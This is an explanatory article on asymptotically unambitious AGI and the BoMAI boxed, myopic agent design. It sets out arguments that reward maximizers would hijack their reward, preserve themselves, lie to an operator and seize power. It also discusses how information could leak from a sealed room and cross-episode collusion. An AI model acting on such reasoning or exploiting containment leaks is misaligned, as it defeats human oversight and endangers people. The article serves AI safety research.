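# Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence

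## Why a reward-maximizing agent is expected to seek power

An asymptotically unambitious agent is a theoretical AI that learns from reward to solve general problems and, after enough experience, has no reason to gain power over the world beyond its task. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) formalizes the idea in a design called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) and proves, under stated assumptions, that the design has this property. An agent is unambitious if it has no instrumental reason to shape the world outside the sealed room where it works, because nothing out there can affect the reward it is maximizing. It is asymptotically unambitious if this holds from some episode (a fixed block of timesteps) onward, though the definition doesn't specify which one.

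People discussed an early version on an online forum in early 2019. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter posted the paper as a preprint that May and presented it at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in February 2020. The proceedings version (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) is dated 3 April 2020. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a journal version published a year later, extends the conference paper.

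The design responds to the argument that a capable enough machine whose aim is reward would try to take control of whatever delivers the reward, and of anyone who might get in the way.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning gets a machine to do a task without spelling out how. The machine (the agent) interacts with its surroundings (the environment) in cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. The agent tries to make its total reward large. Rewards can be scarce. In an example from Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a chess player gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times, so the agent has to work out which of its moves led to the result.

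Reward maximization is attractive because a single algorithm could in principle do any job that people can reward. Cohen and colleagues break the plan into steps. The first are to construct a reward signal that expresses our satisfaction and to design an algorithm that learns to maximize expected reward. The last step, which is the problematic one, is to make sure that doing the task brings the agent more reward than anything else it could do.

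To choose well, an agent needs some idea of what its actions lead to. A world-model is a hypothesis about this: given everything that has happened so far and the next action, it assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward. A Bayesian agent holds many world-models at once and gives each a weight. The weight before any evidence is the prior, the weight after evidence is the posterior, and Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

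$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{w(\nu)\,P_\nu(h)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,P_{\nu'}(h)}$$

Here $w(\nu)$ is the prior weight of world-model $\nu$, and $P_\nu(h)$ is the probability that $\nu$ assigned to the observed history $h$. Models that assigned $h$ a higher probability gain weight relative to the others.

Suppose an agent answers arithmetic questions and a person at a keyboard rewards it. The agent considers two world-models. In Task, the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, except that a fault rewards one wrong answer in a hundred. In Key, the reward depends on which key the person presses, and the person presses the wrong key after one wrong answer in ten. Both models predict a reward after every right answer, so right answers don't change their weights. Suppose Task starts with a weight of 0.8 and Key with 0.2, and then a wrong answer is rewarded. Task gave that event a probability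 of 0.01 and Key gave it 0.1, so multiplying weight by probability gives 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 for Task and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for Key. Dividing each by their sum, 0.028, leaves Task with about 0.29 and Key with about 0.71. A second rewarded mistake raises Key to about 0.96. Each unrewarded mistake shifts the odds towards Task by a factor of only 1.1, while each rewarded one shifts them towards Key by a factor of 10.

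### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is this recipe without any practical limits. Its world-models are all the environments that a computer program could generate. Its prior favours short programs: a program $\ell$ bits long gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so that a program ten bits shorter than its rival starts with 1,024 times the weight. Hutter writes the whole agent in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

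The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of every program $q$ that produces exactly the observations and rewards in question when a universal computer $U$ runs it on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The square bracket is the total reward from the present cycle, $k$, to the end of the agent's life, $m$. Through the alternating maxima and sums, AIXI looks ahead much as a chess engine does, but it takes a weighted average over the environment's possible replies instead of assuming the worst one. AIXI needs no separate rule for learning, because a program that contradicts the history drops out of the last sum.

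Nobody can run this agent, because its prior rests on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates a given environment. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, notes that this quantity is incomputable. Hutter's more exact term is limit-computable, meaning that a procedure can converge on AIXI's choice of action but can never confirm that it has reached it. Scaled-down approximations can be run. One of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Hutter among its authors, finds that practical algorithms that scale are still lacking, and that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computing power for linear gains.

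AIXI is the best possible agent only in a narrow sense. According to Genewein and colleagues, no other agent collects more expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the prior, though another agent may do better in any particular one. AIXI's behaviour also depends heavily on the prior. Researchers once conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), this is false in general, because there are bad universal priors under which AIXI never does. A theorem in *AIXIjs* shows that for almost any computable policy, there is a universal prior under which that policy is uniquely optimal as long as its expected reward stays above a small threshold. An agent with such a prior can keep following that policy and never try the action that would have shown it something better.

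Cohen and colleagues reason about AIXI, which nobody can build, because they consider "future AI" an informal concept. They argue that without a well-defined algorithm in its place, all analysis of its safety would be hand-waving. AIXI is defined precisely enough to prove things about, but it is far removed from real systems. Whether a neural network trained with rewards comes to pursue reward at all is a separate and disputed question.

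### Power as a means to almost any end

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that harmless goals are not enough to make a machine harmless. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, illustrates this with a robot that has no malice and no goal besides playing chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, which is a very bad outcome by its own standard, so it will act to prevent that. More computers would improve its play, so it has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself. A later restatement, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), adds that the robot would need money for chess books and tutors.

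Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter summarize the Instrumental Convergence Thesis as the claim that an agent with a goal is likely to pursue power, meaning a position that makes arbitrary goals easier to achieve.

Omohundro's argument is about systems that choose actions in the world by their likely effect on a goal, and what those systems would do once they became sufficiently powerful. It doesn't cover chess programs, which search only over chess moves. AIXI fits his description about as well as any system could. Its hypotheses include every computable account of the world, including the people and power cables in it, and it plans over all of them to the end of its lifetime.

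### The case for reward hijacking

For an agent that maximizes reward, the general thesis takes a more specific form, which Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter call reward hijacking: taking control of the process that delivers reward instead of doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. According to GreaterWrong's *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early form of the argument about AIXI. The full argument has four premises: the agent learns how its reward reaches it; controlling that delivery yields more reward than the task does; a capable agent finds a plan for taking control; and people who might interfere with the plan are obstacles to it.

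The argument starts from Key, the world-model in the arithmetic example in which reward depends on which key a person presses. In the real set-up, Key is true. The 2021 paper by Cohen and colleagues makes the same point about AIXI. If a probabilistic computer program could simulate the world, then AIXI's class includes a model in which reward depends on the keys of a certain computer, and because that model is correct, it will likely come to dominate the agent's beliefs.

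Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that this could happen even if the operator never made a mistake, so that the evidence always fit Task as well as Key. When people send a large reward to signal that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent has to infer what that something is, and one candidate is the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute that candidate, because the reward was sent every time people were satisfied. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an account of the same paper for a general audience, gives an example of what might follow. An agent gets reward when its camera detects a smiling human. It takes seriously the possibility that only the state of the camera matters, and tries glueing a photograph of a smiling human onto the lens. The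 reward arrives, and after that the agent has little use for actual smiles. This step is weaker than a theorem about all learners. In the 2022 abstract, the agent concludes only that the sending "may" be what counts, and the Oxford account attaches a couple of assumptions.

That controlling the delivery pays better than the task is the part with the cleanest mathematics, which comes from Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They give an AIXI-like agent access to a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets it rewrite its own inputs before they reach it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $P$ be the probability the agent assigns to there being such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Programming the box to output a constant 1 is worth more than $P$. Ignoring the box is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$,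 even on the generous assumption that honest work earns the maximum in any world without a box. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The agent has to be about 67% sure that the box exists before it switches if its average honest reward is 0.5, and about 91% sure if that reward is 0.9. A higher reward for honest work therefore delays the switch, but it prevents the switch only if honest work always earns the maximum, because Ring and Orseau assume an agent that has already explored enough to become as confident as necessary. They applied similar reasoning to three other kinds of agent, and only the one that aims to gain knowledge avoided constant use of the box. They present their results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems with proofs.

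Omohundro pointed out in his talk that the result depends on what the agent is maximizing. A chess robot whose utility is a register that counts its wins can increment the register without playing chess. He said this problem does not arise if the robot's utility is defined over what happens in the world. In reinforcement learning, however, a reward is much more like the register, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that rewards alone cannot teach an agent to care about what they represent in the world.

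Hutter himself once guessed, in his 2012 overview, that AIXI would probably not hack its own reward. He compared reward hacking to taking drugs, which shortens an addict's life and so reduces total reward. He referred readers to Ring and Orseau, who had already noted where the comparison fails. Their agent can still reason and receive information from the world, so it can hack its reward and look after itself too. By 2019 Hutter had co-authored a paper that takes AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" for granted.

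The 2021 paper claims that if some policy would let AIXI take over the world and maximize its own reward, AIXI would find and execute it. This is slightly too strong, because a bad prior could keep AIXI from ever learning enough to find that policy. This exception offers designers little reassurance, since an agent too badly set up to discover how its reward works will probably fail at many ordinary tasks as well.

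Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter also argue that no amount of care in specifying the objective closes every loophole if a takeover could give the agent arbitrary power to intervene in its own reward. Their argument counters a common response to reward hacking, which is to blame careless designers for cases like those in Victoria Krakovna's bibliography of artificial optimizers that gamed their objectives.

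An agent that did nothing but feed itself reward through its delusion box would be useless but harmless. Ring and Orseau explain why a reward-maximizer would also protect its own code, which makes it dangerous. In the second half of their paper, the agent's code is part of the environment, so the environment can change it. They consider a special case in which the agent's program is either intact or replaced by a "simpleton" that sets the box to output zero. With the box, an intact agent gets the maximum reward at every step and a replaced one gets none, so the agent maximizes reward by preserving its code. The optimal reward-maximizer therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival. Ring and Orseau show this for an agent that already knows its environment, and they think it reasonable that a learning agent would come to behave the same way.

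An agent does not have to use violence to survive. Ring and Orseau list hiding and negotiating alongside eliminating threats as ways for another of their agents, one that pursues a fixed goal, to reach safety. The University of Oxford account of the 2022 paper explains why a truce with people might not last. With the photograph in place, the agent might eliminate anyone who could take it down. It could also always spend more energy on defenses for its sensors, even against the remote chance of a comet, and a maximizer would never treat those defenses as good enough. People need energy too, for growing food among other things, and Cohen and his co-authors conclude, subject to two assumptions, that such an agent would outcompete humanity for it. They went further in a plain-language article for The Decoder, writing that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would likely be incompatible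 with humanity's survival.

But the takeover and the fortress increase an agent's reward only if it is still collecting reward when they are finished. If the last reward it is maximizing arrives before its actions can affect the outside world, seizing power there brings it no reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed BoMAI to meet this condition.

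## What unambitious means, and the sealed room meant to secure it

The name BoMAI contains the design's two main ideas. "Boxed" means the agent's computer is in a sealed room. "Myopic" means the agent chooses its actions only for the reward it gets in the current episode. Neither alone is enough to make an agent unambitious.

### The operator, the door and the zeros

The agent can act only by printing text. At each timestep, it prints a string of limited length on a screen in front of a person in the room, called the operator. The operator types a string back, which becomes the agent's observation, and enters a reward between 0 and 1.

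Cohen and colleagues stress that the operator is there to score results, not for safety. A program could give the rewards for a simple task, but a person has to do it when nobody knows how to score the result automatically, such as when the task is to make a good argument or propose a promising research agenda.

The room has one door, and while it is closed no information is supposed to get out. The operator can press a button to leave at any time, but before the door opens, the computer completes the episode by giving the agent an empty observation and a reward of 0 for every remaining timestep. Suppose an episode has ten timesteps, and the operator gives 0.8 at each of the first six and then presses the button. The agent's total for the episode is 4.8, and nothing that happens afterwards can raise it. The next episode begins when an operator comes in and starts it, which locks the door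 again. Each episode has a time limit. The computer has no connection to the outside, and its operating system is formally verified, meaning that a mathematical proof shows its code meets its specification.

The zeros give the agent an incentive to lie when a truthful answer would make the operator leave the room. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes on decision theory, pointed this out in the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the 2019 forum post in which Cohen presented the early version of the design. Suppose the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they call for emergency treatment, and the correct answer is yes. If the agent says yes, the operator leaves and the agent gets zeros, so it does better by answering no. Wei Dai later suggested letting the operator enter one total reward instead of a reward at every timestep, which would remove the incentive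 to keep the operator in the room. Cohen agreed that a single reward could end the episode. The published design still has a reward at every timestep, so the problem remains.

### Why outside power brings no reward

Cohen and colleagues give a four-step argument that this agent has no use for power outside the room:

1. BoMAI selects actions only to maximize the reward for its current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
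3. By that time, it has already received all of the episode's rewards.
4. So affecting the outside world in one way rather than another does nothing for the reward it is maximizing.

The first step is a matter of how the algorithm works. At timestep $j$ of episode $i$, the quantity that BoMAI maximizes is

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<(i,j)})=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,j')}\;\middle|\;h_{<(i,j)}\right]$$

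Here $h_{<(i,j)}$ is everything that has happened so far, $\pi$ is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and $\nu$ is a world-model. The formula gives the reward the agent can expect if it follows $\pi$ and the world behaves as $\nu$ predicts. The sum runs from the present timestep to $m-1$, the last timestep of the episode, so it includes no rewards from episode $i+1$. In the formula for AIXI, $m$ stood for the end of the agent's life, but here it is the number of timesteps in one episode.

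Suppose some text would lead the operator to leave the room and, knowingly or not, set up a machine that feeds the computer the maximum reward from then on. An agent that maximizes its total reward over a long life could accept almost any loss now to bring this about. BoMAI would gain nothing from it, because the machine's rewards would all arrive in later episodes, which BoMAI doesn't value. If the operator left early, BoMAI would also lose the rewards it could have earned in the remaining timesteps.

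Myopia limits the agent's goals, but the agent still learns from the whole history $h$, back to the first episode. Its output can also affect the outside world, since an operator who leaves the room with a good research proposal may change a great deal. The claim is only that the agent did not choose the proposal to bring about those changes.

One commenter on the forum post worried that the system might "feel rewarded" by knowing that it would dominate the universe in the future, and so hide code in its output that would create copies of the system. Cohen replied that he saw no mapping from these concepts to the agent's rule for selecting actions. He is right about BoMAI, because its rule is the formula above, which includes only the current episode's rewards.

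Cohen and his co-authors also present the argument as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. During an episode, the agent's actions affect the state of the room, including the operator, and that state determines the next observation and reward. The room and the outside world influence each other only between episodes, when the operator can leave and return.

The graph shows every route by which an action could affect a reward, and none leads from an action in episode 5 through the outside world to a reward in episode 5. An action in episode 5 changes the room, and the room changes the outside world once the door opens. The outside world then affects the room when episode 6 begins, and through it the rewards of episode 6.

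Cohen's team draws on work on such diagrams by Everitt and colleagues (2019). In their terms, roughly, an agent has an intervention incentive on some part of the world if a change there would let it get more reward, and the incentive is actionable if the agent's own actions could produce the change. An agent might get more reward from an operator who slept well last night, but that incentive isn't actionable because the agent can't change the past. The sealed room leaves BoMAI with no actionable intervention incentive on the state of the outside world.

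The agent may well know that there is an outside world. According to Cohen and colleagues, a sufficiently advanced agent would infer this without observing it directly. The operator who returns for episode 6 has had experiences that nothing in the room can explain. The argument therefore doesn't depend on keeping the agent ignorant of the outside world.

### A fact about the room and a belief of the agent

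Cohen and colleagues call an agent "properly unambitious" if its setup makes outside interventions useless in fact. But an agent plans with its world-model, so it is actually unambitious only if outside interventions are also useless according to that model. They conclude more generally that a causal graph with nice properties doesn't show that an agent in the situation it describes will behave nicely.

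Even in a perfect room, an agent could falsely believe that some event outside would raise its reward for the current episode. It would then have a reason to bring that event about, for instance by talking the operator into doing something after leaving. The room guarantees that such a plan won't raise its reward, but it doesn't stop the agent from trying, and the people outside would still have to deal with the consequences.

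The box has to work, because an agent that falsely believed it did could learn otherwise. One commenter on the forum post, who liked the distinction between what the agent can do and what it believes it can do, wondered whether the belief alone would be enough. It might be for a while, but evidence of a leak would count against any of BoMAI's world-models without one. A capable agent would probably find such evidence sooner than a weak one, so the false belief would be least reliable in capable agents, where people most needed it. If the seal is real, the agent only has to learn the truth. In the abstract of their 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues describe the uselessness of outside interventions as a "true fact" that the agent's world-model eventually incorporates.

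BoMAI does not know at first that it gets no more reward in an episode once the door opens. Cohen and his co-authors expect it to learn this early, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there, though they describe this informal expectation as hand-waving. The mentor, a second person who chooses the agent's actions in some episodes, could help teach this by having the operator leave early. BoMAI could still falsely believe that what counts is a number in the computer's memory, which someone could alter later. The design needs a penalty on memory use to deal with that.

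### Unambitious, not benign

At first Cohen called his agent "benign". Wei Dai objected that this use of the word matched neither ordinary usage nor any earlier technical definition. An agent "benign" in this sense would still manipulate the operator into giving it the maximum reward, if it could. Cohen answered that he meant an agent without instrumental goals in the outside world, and that the intuition behind the word was "not existentially dangerous". Wei Dai thought this also claimed too much, since manipulating one person could have powerful effects outside the room even if the agent wasn't trying to cause them.

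The participants also considered "aligned" and "domesticated", and one of them proposed "unambitious". Cohen had offered prizes for good comments and awarded $20 for the objection. The paper had its present title when he put it online in May 2019. In an update to *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, he explained that he suspected the agent was benign for its entire lifetime, but that the title claimed only what he had shown formally. The published paper still uses "benign" as a technical term for certain world-models. Cohen has since replaced much of the mathematics that the forum discussed, but Wei Dai's point did not depend on it and still applies to the published agent, although the new title avoids claiming otherwise.

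An unambitious agent is not necessarily aligned in the sense of sharing people's goals. Suppose BoMAI worked out from the operator's remarks that a nearby dam was about to fail. It would have no reason to warn anyone unless doing so would earn it reward.

The agent isn't obedient either, because it pursues reward rather than following instructions. Cohen conceded on the forum that it was a bit sloppy to claim the agent would accomplish "whatever task we wanted". If the operator hands out rewards at random, the agent won't do the task. It also can only do tasks that an operator can reward without leaving the room. The medical question shows that it may even work against what the operator needs.

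An unambitious agent can still be harmful, since a bad answer can do damage outside the room even if the agent has no interest in that damage. The agent may also seek power inside the room. Cohen and his co-authors write only that any power it would seek is "bounded in scope to within the box".

### Why a box or a short horizon is not enough

An unambitious agent has nothing to gain by leaving its box, which is different from being unable to leave. In BoMAI's case, what the agent wants depends on the box. One forum commenter assumed otherwise, arguing that the box needn't be secure if the AI doesn't want to leave it, and that the AI needn't be safe if it can't leave. Another comment attributed the design's safety mainly to how easily the agent could manipulate the operator. Cohen disagreed, writing that the safety came from the agent's lack of instrumental goals in the outside world, and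 that it lacks them if and only if the box is secure.

The room alone would not make AIXI unambitious. AIXI plans for reward over its whole life, so its plans can extend beyond the opening of the door. It could serve the operator very well for months while steering them towards building something outside, such as a second machine that obeys it. The room would slow this down, but would prevent it only if nobody ever acted on anything the agent wrote, and then there would be no point in running it.

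A short horizon on its own fails for a different reason. In AI safety via debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Wei Dai asked whether it had the same safety property as BoMAI. Cohen answered that it did not, because each debater has an incentive to get the operator to create another AI that would take over the world, replace the operator and settle the debate in that debater's favour. Even a debater that cares only about the verdict could benefit from this if the takeover happened before the verdict. Wei Dai then suggested putting the debaters and the judge in a room whose door ends the episode, and Cohen replied that with a few other parts of his early design added, this would be more or less BoMAI.

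### Would the room hold?

The second step of the argument, that the agent cannot affect the outside world during an episode, is a claim about physics and engineering. One forum commenter asked Cohen to make clear that he was requiring, not assuming, that information could get out only if the door opened. Whoever built the room would have to assume that the AI had already won over the operator, and find and close every other way out.

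In an appendix to the conference paper, Cohen and colleagues describe a room to this specification. The operator sits in a glass box. A near-vacuum surrounds it, followed by a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage, which blocks electromagnetic signals. Airtight doors lead through each layer. The computer is inside the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen through the glass but can't touch the hardware. Instead of using a keyboard, the operator types by interrupting laser beams that shine through the glass box. Interrupting one of the beams ends the episode. Pressure sensors monitor both vacuums. If the pressure rises in either, for example because someone has broken the glass, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation. Cohen and his co-authors think the operator's job would still be much safer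 than a coal miner's or an astronaut's.

They don't give a price, but they call the room elaborate and "well within the budget of a nation or a large company". Their case that it would hold rests on three assumptions:

- Information can cross space only through waves in matter (such as sound), packets of matter, light or gravitational waves.
- The operator can't start a nuclear reaction using only their body and clothes.
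- The operator can't control any emission from their body of massive particles that pass through glass.

Vibration is the hardest channel to close because, unless the whole apparatus is in orbit, at least one solid support has to run through the vacuums to hold up the glass box, and the operator could tap a message into it. The operator's limited energy during an episode rules out signalling at very high frequencies, and very low frequencies can't carry much information in the time available. The support has to handle the frequencies in between in two stages. One part weakens the vibrations, for example by detecting each wave and producing another that cancels it. The next part adds enough random noise to mask whatever is left.

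Cohen and his co-authors also consider exotic ways for information to leave the room. A human body blocks slightly more neutrinos than air does, though neutrinos pass through nearly everything, so the operator could in theory send a message to a neutrino detector outside by moving around the room. But a typical person blocks only about one neutrino every few years. Gravitational waves from the operator's movements would be far too weak to detect with any known material.

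The argument is careful, but it only outlines a room, and nobody has tested it. "Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence" says it doesn't aim to solve the design of the vibration-damping support rigorously. The paper concludes that builders could keep the information leaving the room below a chosen number of bits. This is slightly weaker than the four-step argument requires, because the causal graph has no influence leaving the room at all.

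Some readers doubted that any room would be secure enough. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, one commenter called Cohen's first sketch thorough engineering but would not trust it to contain a superintelligent AI because there were too many unknown unknowns. The computer, its power supply, the cooling, the air and the input and output equipment could each offer a side channel. Cohen replied that the computer and its power supply would be inside the inner wall, and that the operator could make do with an oxygen tank and perhaps some ice on the floor. Capping the computer's power use would also limit how much noise the builders had to generate to mask any signal from it.

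More fundamentally, the commenter argued that nobody can prove anything physically impossible, only impossible under some model of physics, and that a superintelligent AI would probably understand physics better than we do. Cohen accepted that his proof had to rest on a physical assumption, but he considered the assumption extremely likely to hold for a person and a computer with a limited supply of energy. If scientists discovered a new way to transmit information, people could shut BoMAI down or change the room. His first sketch had also claimed that if BoMAI made the discovery first, nobody outside could pick up the signals because nobody would know they existed. The commenter objected that a channel without human listeners could still move matter or link up with another channel. Cohen agreed that his remark had been hasty, but he still thought any such channel was unlikely to be physically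 possible.

In the same discussion, a commenter doubted that a door wired to end the episode could contain a superintelligent AI, and Cohen replied, "If you're right about this, the setup is not safe." If the agent could use a leak to gain outside power during the episode, it would have the ordinary reasons to seek that power. A more capable agent needs a more secure room because it is better at finding leaks. The conference paper claims that BoMAI would keep to its task even if it became omniscient, but an omniscient agent would know about every leak, so this claim holds only if the room has none that the agent can use.

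Cohen thought that people's intuitions about boxes came largely from the "AI box" experiments, role-plays in which one person plays a boxed AI and tries to persuade another to let it out. He pointed out that the AI in those experiments isn't really boxed, because its words go straight to someone in the outside world. BoMAI's reader is locked in too, so persuading the reader gains the agent nothing unless the door's timing also fails. This addresses the worry about a persuasive agent better than the worry about unknown physics.

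Another commenter expected the owners to be the weak point because they would have a strong incentive to disable the safety measures and run the system continuously in the real world. Cohen doubted that people would do this if they believed the measures were preventing their extinction. He added that his algorithm creates no new pressure to run a dangerous AI. The commenter answered that rival countries would push each other into taking more risks anyway. The theorems can't settle this dispute because they assume the owners keep the room shut.

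### Dealing with other episodes

The argument also treats each episode as separate. One commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* asked whether the agent in episode 117 might realize that it was in a game with the agents of episodes 116 and 118, and trade rewards with them "acausally". In an acausal trade, two parties cooperate without being able to influence each other, because they reason the same way and each takes its own choice as a sign of what the other will do. By trading like this across many episodes, the agents could together act as one agent that pursues long-term goals.

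Suppose that in each episode the agent can help its successor by giving up 0.1 of its own reward to raise the successor's by 0.5. If the agent helps in every episode, each episode after the first ends with 0.4 more reward than if it never helps. The agent in episode 117 might reason that if it helps, the agent in episode 116 probably helped too.

Cohen's answer was that BoMAI is a causal decision theorist, so it considers only what its actions would cause. When episode 117 begins, whatever episode 116 did for it has already happened, and helping episode 118 can't change that. Helping would only reduce its reward by 0.1, so BoMAI doesn't help. This follows from the formula, in which a policy makes a difference only through the actions it selects.

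A further worry was that a causal decision theorist may not remain one, since it may see an advantage in creating agents that reason differently and can sometimes strike better deals. Another participant gave two reasons why this shouldn't matter for BoMAI. The agent works out its whole policy at the start of an episode and cares only about that episode, so it has no reason to change how it reasons partway through. And to have a different agent built, it would need the operator to leave the room, which would end the episode. Cohen agreed, but on the related question of whether causal decision theory is stable under these conditions, he warned that he had not thought about it before and could easily be wrong.

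The commenter who asked about trades also asked whether, if episode 117 starts badly, the agent might try to make the outside world rerun it many times, mostly with high rewards. Cohen replied that in BoMAI's world-models, episode 117 is a single sequence of actions with the observations and rewards that follow, and no action makes it happen twice.

A participant then restated the worry so that it doesn't require episode 117 to happen twice. The agent cares only about its current run, but it doesn't know which run that is. If it can cause many other runs in which episode 117 ends well, it is more likely to be in one of those. The agent would create copies for selfish reasons, to improve its own odds.

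Cohen conceded that a world-model could represent this reasoning by treating the agent's reward as the reward of one instance picked at random from all the instances in the world. He replied that the evidence would rule out that world-model if two instances ever received different observations or rewards. He added that the copies could be created only after the operator had left, so the world-model has the same form as any other in which the current episode's reward depends on what happens after the door opens. The published design relies on its memory penalty to exclude world-models of that form. Its protection against copies therefore depends on which world-model the agent learns, which the room alone doesn't determine.

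## How the agent learns from a human mentor

BoMAI learns its world-model from experience, which includes watching a human mentor act in its place. Cohen and colleagues prove that, given one assumption about the prior, the probability that the agent calls the mentor falls to zero and its expected reward comes to match or exceed what the mentor would earn. These proofs do not rely on the sealed room.

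### One episode, step by step

At the start of episode $i$, BoMAI picks the world-model with the highest posterior weight, its maximum a posteriori model $\hat\nu^{(i)}$, and keeps it for the whole episode.

BoMAI plans with a single model and ignores all the others. In the arithmetic example, where Key has probability 0.71 and Task has 0.29, BoMAI would plan as if Key were certain, while AIXI would average the two models' predictions in those proportions.

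The agent then looks for the policy that earns the most in this episode if the model is right:

$$\pi_i^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\hat\nu^{(i)}}(h_{<i})$$

Here $h_{<i}$ is the history of all earlier episodes, and $V$ is the expected reward for the current one. The policy includes a response to everything the operator might type. The model is a black box that turns histories and actions into probabilities, and it need not contain anything a person would recognize as a room or an operator.

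With probability $p_{\text{exp}}$, BoMAI sets aside its own plan for a whole episode and lets the mentor choose every action. It asks the mentor for these actions rather than trying to compute what the mentor would do.

After each episode, BoMAI updates the weights of its world-models, whether BoMAI or the mentor chose the actions. It also assigns prior weights to a set of hypotheses about the mentor's policy. It updates these weights only after episodes in which the mentor acted, because its own actions are not evidence of how the mentor behaves.

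### When to call the mentor

BoMAI is more likely to call the mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so. Its measure of this is the expected information gain: how far it expects its beliefs to move if the mentor takes the coming episode. Slightly simplified, the formula is

$$\mathrm{IG}=\mathbb{E}_{h_i}\left[\sum_{\nu,\pi}w(\nu,\pi\mid h_{<i}h_i)\,\log\frac{w(\nu,\pi\mid h_{<i}h_i)}{w(\nu,\pi\mid h_{<i})}\right]$$

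The sum runs over all pairs of a world-model $\nu$ and a mentor policy $\pi$. It compares the weight of each pair after an imagined mentor episode $h_i$ with its weight before. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if no weight changes and grows as the weights shift. The expectation averages it over all the ways the episode could go, and here the agent uses every model it has, each according to its weight. The probability of calling the mentor is then

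$$p_{\text{exp}}=\min\{1,\ \eta\,\mathrm{IG}\}$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant that the designers choose.

Suppose the agent knows what the mentor will do but has two equally likely world-models. According to one, the operator will reward the mentor's answer with probability 0.9, and according to the other, with probability 0.1. If the reward comes, Bayes' rule moves the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1. If it doesn't, they move equally far the other way. In both cases the divergence is

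$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.53\text{ bits}$$

With $\eta=0.5$, the agent calls the mentor with a probability of about 0.27.

If later evidence brings the weights to 0.99 and 0.01, the agent expects a reward with probability 0.892. Getting the reward would raise the leading model's weight to about 0.999, an information gain of 0.009 bits. Not getting it, which has probability 0.108, would lower that weight to about 0.92, a gain of 0.15 bits. The average gain is about 0.025 bits, and the agent calls the mentor with probability of about 0.012, or one episode in 80.

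The agent doesn't call the mentor when it expects to learn nothing from the episode. For example, if it is sure that the operator decides the reward for an answer by tossing a fair coin, watching another toss teaches it nothing. The same applies to questions that the mentor can't settle. Two world-models may disagree completely about some answer, but if the mentor would never give that answer, an episode with the mentor won't distinguish them, and the expected information gain is zero however unsure the agent is.

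### Why the calls become rare

Theorem 1, which Cohen and colleagues call Limited Exploration, concerns the squares of these probabilities. Added up over all episodes, they have a finite expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}p_{\text{exp},i}^{\,2}\ \le\ \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}\ <\ \infty$$

Here $\mu$ is the true world-model and $\pi^h$ is the mentor's true policy. $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$, the entropy of the prior, measures in bits how uncertain the agent is at the start. For example, eight equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of three bits.

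The proof works because an agent that starts with finite uncertainty has only a finite amount to learn. If it calls the mentor with probability $p$, it expects to learn at least $p\times\mathrm{IG}$ in that episode, because the expected gain is never negative when the agent acts on its own. The rule for calling the mentor ensures that $p$ is at most $\eta\times\mathrm{IG}$, so $\mathrm{IG}$ is at least $p/\eta$ and the expected learning is at least $p^2/\eta$. The expected learning over the agent's whole life is at most the entropy of the prior, $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$, so the sum of $p^2$ over all episodes is at most $\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)$.

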